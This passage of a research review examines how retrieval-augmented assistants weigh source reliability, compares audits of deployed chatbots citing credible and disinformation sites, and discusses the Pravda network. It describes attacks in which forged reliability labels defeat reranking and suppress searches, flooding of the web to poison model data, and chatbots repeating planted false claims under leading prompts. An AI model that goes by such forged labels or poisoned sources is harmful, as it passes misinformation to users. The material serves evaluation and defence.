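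The strict rule also discards useful information when pages disagree. If two unfamiliar websites make opposite claims and argue equally well, but one is labelled HIGH and the other LOW, a model that cannot use the labels in its verdict can only guess or report that the evidence is insufficient. In the Pogba case, a model might at least recognise the BBC by name.

The strict rule gives only partial protection against forgery, even though the possibility of forgery seems to favour it. The table compares the two approaches, assuming a model follows each one perfectly.

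| Evidence | Labels cannot change the verdict | Reliability shapes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's page, correctly labelled LOW | "Supports", low confidence, asks to search | "Not enough information" |
| The clinic's page, with a forged HIGH label | "Supports", high confidence, no search | "Supports" |
| A genuine hospital's denial, wrongly labelled LOW | "Refutes", low confidence, asks to search | "Not enough information" |

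The strict rule does better in the third case, because the user still gets the hospital's answer. In the second case, both approaches fail, and under the strict rule the forged label prevents the search that might have exposed the clinic. TRUSTSWAP gives some idea of how large this effect could be. With the prompt that stated the rule, raising LOW labels to HIGH reduced search requests from Qwen3-8B by about 74 percentage points. The researchers count this reduction as correct behaviour, which it is if the label is genuine.

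A system could avoid much of the dispute by reporting the source's reliability separately from whether the claim is true. For the clinic's page, it could say that one unreliable source supports the claim and that it has not found enough evidence to decide whether the claim is true. If the answer could affect someone's health, the system should then search further, whatever the label.

### Using reliability to choose the evidence

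A system can also use reliability to decide what the model reads. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a number for its type of source:

score = similarity × λ.

They set λ at 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government documents, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They chose these values using their own judgement rather than data.

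The test used only ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which were false. The share of the top five results that matched the question's topic rose from 48% to 72%, but this does not show that the results were accurate. The share that were false fell only from 32% to 28%, even though every false document carried a label with a low λ. The share of false results fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

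A forged label would defeat the method. For example, an AI-generated page with false advice might have a similarity of 0.8 to the question, and a relevant clinical trial 0.5. With correct labels, the page scores 0.24 and the trial 0.475. If the page is falsely labeled as peer-reviewed research, it scores 0.76 and ranks above the trial. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that forged labels would bypass the penalty completely. They note in a caption that false documents with forged labels were harder to suppress, but they give no rates in the text and leave proper testing to future work.

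How easily someone can forge a label depends on where the system gets it. If pages declare their own type, anyone can write "peer-reviewed". If the system looks up the web address in a list, the forger has to get a site onto the list or publish on one already listed. A rule that trusts every .edu address would be easier to exploit than a list, since many universities let students publish pages.

Jiang and colleagues' ReliableRAG breaks documents into short statements and uses a model, rather than publisher labels, to score each one for credibility. The score depends on whether the things the statement mentions exist and whether the stated relationship between them is real. The system combines this score with the statement's relevance and links the best statements into a chain of reasoning.

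Jiang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets built on Wikipedia. Each question requires facts from several documents, and the researchers added one false document per question. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave exactly the reference answer. Where there are two figures, one is for an ideal setting and the other for credibility scores that a model generated.

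| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Credibility scores in the prompt (ideal / generated) | 48.4% / 38.5% | 30.7% / 23.4% | 20.1% / 15.3% |
| CrAM (ideal / generated) | 50.8% / 33.4% | 20.0% / 19.2% | 19.8% / 8.3% |
| ReliableRAG (ideal / generated) | 53.4% / 40.3% | 45.4% / 29.9% | 29.1% / 19.5% |

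These figures are for the version of ReliableRAG that did better with generated scores. Credibility-aware generation exactly matched the reference answer only 5.8% of the time on HotPotQA, even in the ideal setting. That figure understates how often it was right, because it tended to add long explanations.

With generated scores, ReliableRAG performed about 2 to 7 points better than putting the scores in the prompt. It performed 10 to 16 points worse with generated scores than in the ideal setting. Better scores would therefore probably help more than a more elaborate way of using them.

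Forging a publisher's label would not raise a false statement's score in ReliableRAG, because the score does not depend on the publisher. But the model that assigns the scores has to detect false statements using what it learned in training. That training probably included much of Wikipedia, and may well have covered the fact that vitamin C does not prevent Lyme disease. The model would be less useful for claims about a new drug or a little-known supplement, where a fact-checker most needs to know who is making the claim.

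## Audits and case reports of deployed assistants

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the documents, the labels or both. With a public assistant such as ChatGPT, the company's software selects which pages to search and cite. Outside auditors can only ask questions and examine the answers, so they can record what reaches users but often cannot explain why.

### What four assistants cited

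For a study that appeared at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, Vykopal and colleagues collected 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, with 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs in various countries. In the second half of 2025, they asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about each claim in six ways, using the ordinary web interfaces with search switched on.

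They first scored the credibility of the cited sources, mainly with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They counted sources rated "mixed" as neither credible nor non-credible. They then had a Llama model split each answer into factual statements and judge whether the cited pages supported each one.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
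| Non-credible sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Statements supported by any cited source | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Statements supported by a credible source | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |
| Average sources per answer | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Answers citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

Perplexity did best on both scores. Qwen Chat cited credible sources more often than GPT-5 did, but its answers followed their sources less closely, so a good result on one score does not guarantee a good result on the other. The two support figures are averaged over different sets of statements, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. For example, the share of Qwen Chat's health answers with credible support (80.8%) is higher than the share with any support (77.3%).

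Only about 2% of the sources the OpenAI models cited were non-credible, but the models cited so many pages that about one in seven answers included a disinformation site.

The audit did not record whether an answer accepted or rejected the claim, so a link to a disinformation site may come from an answer that debunks the claim. The claims were also relatively easy to look up, since each had a published fact-check. About 89% of the OpenAI models' answers cited at least one fact-checking site. Credible evidence was scarcer for local claims, where the share of statements it supported ranged from 53% (Qwen Chat) to 67% (Perplexity).

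GPT-5 sometimes switched into a slower "thinking" mode. In the 58 conversations where it did, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. Extra reasoning may have helped it choose better pages, but because GPT-5 switched modes automatically, the questions in the two groups may also have differed.

### Asking as a believer

Half the prompts came from an imagined fact-checker and half from someone who already believed the claim. A believer might write that certain discoveries had shown the claim to be true and ask for supporting details.

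The user's wording made little difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user sounded like a believer, and GPT-5's rose from 1.9% to 2.2%. Qwen Chat's barely changed, and Perplexity's fell slightly. Even the GPT-4o increase was within the margins of error. Support for the statements in the answers changed by about 1 percentage point at most.

The comparison may understate the effect of wording, because one of the three fact-checker prompts also assumed the claim was true. It began with "Given that", followed by the claim and a request for evidence. The audit did not measure whether the assistant agreed with the claim, which a believer's wording could also affect.

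### Faithful answers from poor sources

Qwen Chat seldom cited non-credible sources, but when an answer cited at least one, such sources supported about 60% of its factual statements. An answer that relies on non-credible sources can still score well for following them, as with Tool-MAD's faithfulness score.

The four assistants cited disinformation sites most often on the war in Ukraine, 129 times in total. About three quarters of these citations led to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-5 cited the Russian foreign ministry's website 18 times, more than any other non-credible source. That site is a good source for what the ministry says but a poor one for whether it is true, and the audit's ratings do not distinguish between these uses.

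### A curated collection against the open web

An assistant can avoid such sources by answering only from a trusted collection. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. They were preparing an Icelandic public information service about the European Union for a referendum on reopening membership talks.

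A system built on Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once by searching the web and once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service, mostly more than a decade earlier. Five social science students who knew the subject reviewed 449 of the answers. The table combines two of their judgements, whether the response answered the question and whether it was publishable with minor edits. The figures are calculated from the published percentages and rounded.

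| Out of 100 reviews | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question and publishable | 42 | 66 |
| Answered the question but not publishable | 6 | 26 |
| Did not answer the question | 52 | 9 |

With the web, the service produced more usable answers, and also about four times as many answers that addressed the question but were unfit to publish. When the collection lacked the necessary material, the model usually indicated this. A public body may do much less harm by admitting this than by publishing a bad answer, although a citizen who gets no answer may ask a commercial chatbot instead.

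Critics have long objected that no approved list covers every question. That is clearly true here, but the number of questions left uncovered depends on the collection. These articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and many questions were about politics in 2026, so newer articles would probably have covered more of them.

Reviewers also flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the curated ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant and curated articles only as outdated. Most of the web flags (87 of 110) were for untrustworthiness, often because the page was an opinion piece or came from a partisan outlet. Few answers had two reviewers, so most flags reflect one person's opinion.

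Web answers with flagged sources were not significantly worse at addressing the question, staying on topic or avoiding invented statements. Reviewers judged them publishable less often (47% against 81%), but a reader without the reviewers' knowledge would have seen few signs of a problem.

In a separate test, Einarsson and colleagues found that instructing the model to prefer a list of trusted websites raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. Software that blocked every other site would have raised the share to 100% but reduced coverage.

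Small technical changes may have mattered more. In the main comparison, the web system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster. The separate test, run within days of the main comparison, used the same model and questions but collected citations in a different format. In that test, the system cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. Audit results for one version of an assistant may therefore not hold for the next.

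Since the curated system usually indicates when it has no answer, a service could search its own collection first and use the web only when that fails. It could also tell the reader whether an answer came from the collection or the web. Nobody tested this arrangement in the Icelandic study, and answers to the half of the questions that the collection missed would still have the web's problems.

### When the collection contains the fact-check

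*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, reports a much larger improvement on American political claims. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises the results. The researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years and asked them to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received.

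Without outside material, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro-F1 across the six ratings. Turning on reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, while Google's models rarely found relevant sources. The researchers then supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and the best system's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

This is an impressive result for looking up an existing fact-check. It is weaker evidence that the models can judge claims, because the summaries came from the organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, and an article written to justify a rating will usually reveal it. Every test claim also had such an article, so the study does not measure how many claims a curated collection would miss, such as those made this morning.

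The study also found that nearly 99% of the sources cited by models with web search were "Generally Credible" by NewsGuard's ratings. But web search improved the models' verdicts much less than the summaries did. As in the CONFACT tests, a credible page may contain little information about the claim.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

The most disputed audits concern the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The sites published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month.

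NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, analysts asked whether it was true (an "innocent" prompt), asked a question that assumed it was true (a "leading" prompt), and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation (a "malign" prompt). Of the 450 responses, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

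*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reports a much lower figure. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
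|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different claims or questions | 15 | 13 |
| Prompt styles | Innocent, leading and malign | A neutral question requiring "yes" or "no" |
| Answers repeating or supporting the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits' results differ much less on how often chatbots cite the network than on how often they repeat its false claims. Excluding the two chatbots that never cite sources raises NewsGuard's citation rate to about 16%.

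Prompt style probably explains part of the difference. A chatbot that followed every malign prompt and debunked the false claim in every other prompt would have scored 33% in NewsGuard's test. Prompt style cannot explain the whole difference, because some chatbots also failed on neutral questions. NewsGuard did not break down the published total by prompt style, so readers cannot tell how often an ordinary question produced a false answer.

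NewsGuard also scored answers more strictly, counting one as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of confusing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's rules have a separate category for debunking, but without all the prompts and answers, outsiders can't check how analysts scored answers that fell between repeating a claim and debunking it.

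The smaller rate comes from asking 13 questions 32 times each, which is not equivalent to 416 independent tests. Three of the four chatbots changed their answers in only 3% to 4% of cases, so many of the repeated answers add little information.

The average also hides large differences between products. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but Copilot gave almost all the answers that cited the Pravda network. Up to a third of Copilot's 104 answers may have cited it.

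Of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network, four used it to support a false claim. Only one of the other 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the network's claims as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the network more credit than it deserves even if the answer doesn't endorse them.

### Gaps in the news or deliberate flooding

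NewsGuard attributes its results to "LLM grooming", which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb and reproduce it. The term comes from the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit whose researchers explain the tactic in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Alyukov and colleagues instead blame data voids, subjects on which reputable sources have published little. None of the 96 answers to their three broad questions cited the network. One of those questions was whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, which reputable newspapers have covered extensively. All the citations appeared in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, a claim those newspapers have had little reason to mention.

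This pattern is good evidence that gaps in coverage matter. It does not rule out manipulation, since anyone trying to mislead a chatbot would have reason to target those gaps. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

Citations are also a poor test of what a model learned in training, because a chatbot that had absorbed a false claim could repeat it without linking to anything. In NewsGuard's audit, about 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers, false or not, linked to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. In those cases, the model may have learned the claim in training, found it on another site or accepted the user's premise.

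*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and reports further signs that models had ingested them. This makes it more plausible that the pages reached training data. To show that they changed a model's answers, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without them.

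*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They cite NewsGuard's one-third figure as a reason. The filter may be sensible even if that figure is too high, because leaving these sites out does a model little harm. But it would not remove the same stories from the outlets the network copies, and it could miss the new web addresses the network keeps adding.

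Other audits count a wider range of sources. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 prompts in five languages. Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. Alyukov and colleagues found 8%, but they counted only Pravda sites, so the two results don't conflict. Russian state media may also be an appropriate source for an answer about the Kremlin's position on peace talks.

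In July 2026, Euronews reported that researchers had found mainstream chatbots citing sanctioned outlets (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

### Invented facts that assistants repeated

Individual cases can show that a problem happens, though not how common it is. In the simplest one, which Einarsson and colleagues mention, a BBC journalist published a made-up claim on a personal web page in 2026, and mainstream assistants were repeating it as fact within a day. Because he had invented the claim, nobody needed to investigate whether it might be true. Like the false hospital page about tick bites, his page needed neither a reputation nor a long history.

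Another case involved a false story that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. The platform's owner and Ukrainian officials both said it had never been available in Ukraine. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Zelensky had banned it, six repeated the story as fact. One cited three articles from the Pravda network. A reader might take these for three separate reports of the same event, but the network republishes other people's material.

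This question was worded as if the ban had happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned the platform and required a yes-or-no answer, which made it easier for the chatbot to reject the story. Vykopal and colleagues included the same claim but did not report how the assistants answered it.

The third case involved a staged video that appeared to show fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion burning an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard asked the chatbots whether this had happened, and four said it had, citing the Pravda network. One attributed the story to "an article on Pravda EN" and gave the article's date. That answer would pass a quotation check if it copied the article's words. Even the audit by Vykopal and colleagues might have missed the problem, because their method sets aside statements that only report what a source claims.

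An accurate attribution helps readers who know what the Pravda network is, but others may take "Pravda EN" for an ordinary newspaper. The chatbot could have added that the site republishes Russian propaganda, or looked for an independent report of the event.

NewsGuard did not say which chatbot gave which answer, arguing that the problem affected the whole industry. As a result, readers can't repeat the same questions after each update to check whether the companies responsible have corrected these answers.

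### How the choice of questions sets the rate

An audit's overall rate is an average over the kinds of question it asks:

overall rate = sum of (share of questions of each kind × rate for that kind).

In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, chatbots cited the Pravda network in none of the answers to broad questions and 10.6% of the answers to narrow ones (34 of 320). The overall rate was 8.2% because ten of the 13 questions were narrow. With the same chatbots giving the same answers, a different mixture would produce a different result:

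| Share of narrow questions | Answers citing the Pravda network |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.6% |
| 77% (the actual audit) | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

None of these rates is wrong, but only a rate based on the questions people really ask would estimate how often users see such a citation. NewsGuard's 33.6% estimates how often chatbots repeated a selected set of false claims under three kinds of prompt. It does not mean that a third of chatbot answers about Ukraine, let alone a third of all chatbot answers, contain Russian disinformation.

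Selecting difficult questions is still useful. A company that wants to find faults in its assistant should ask about subjects where reliable pages are scarce. Repeating the same questions after an update can also show whether the assistant has improved, unless the company corrected only those answers.

Estimating the risk to ordinary users requires information that companies hold. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. An auditor could then weight each kind of question by how often people ask it. Auditors should not report only the average, because a rare question about a drug dose can matter more than thousands of questions about celebrities.
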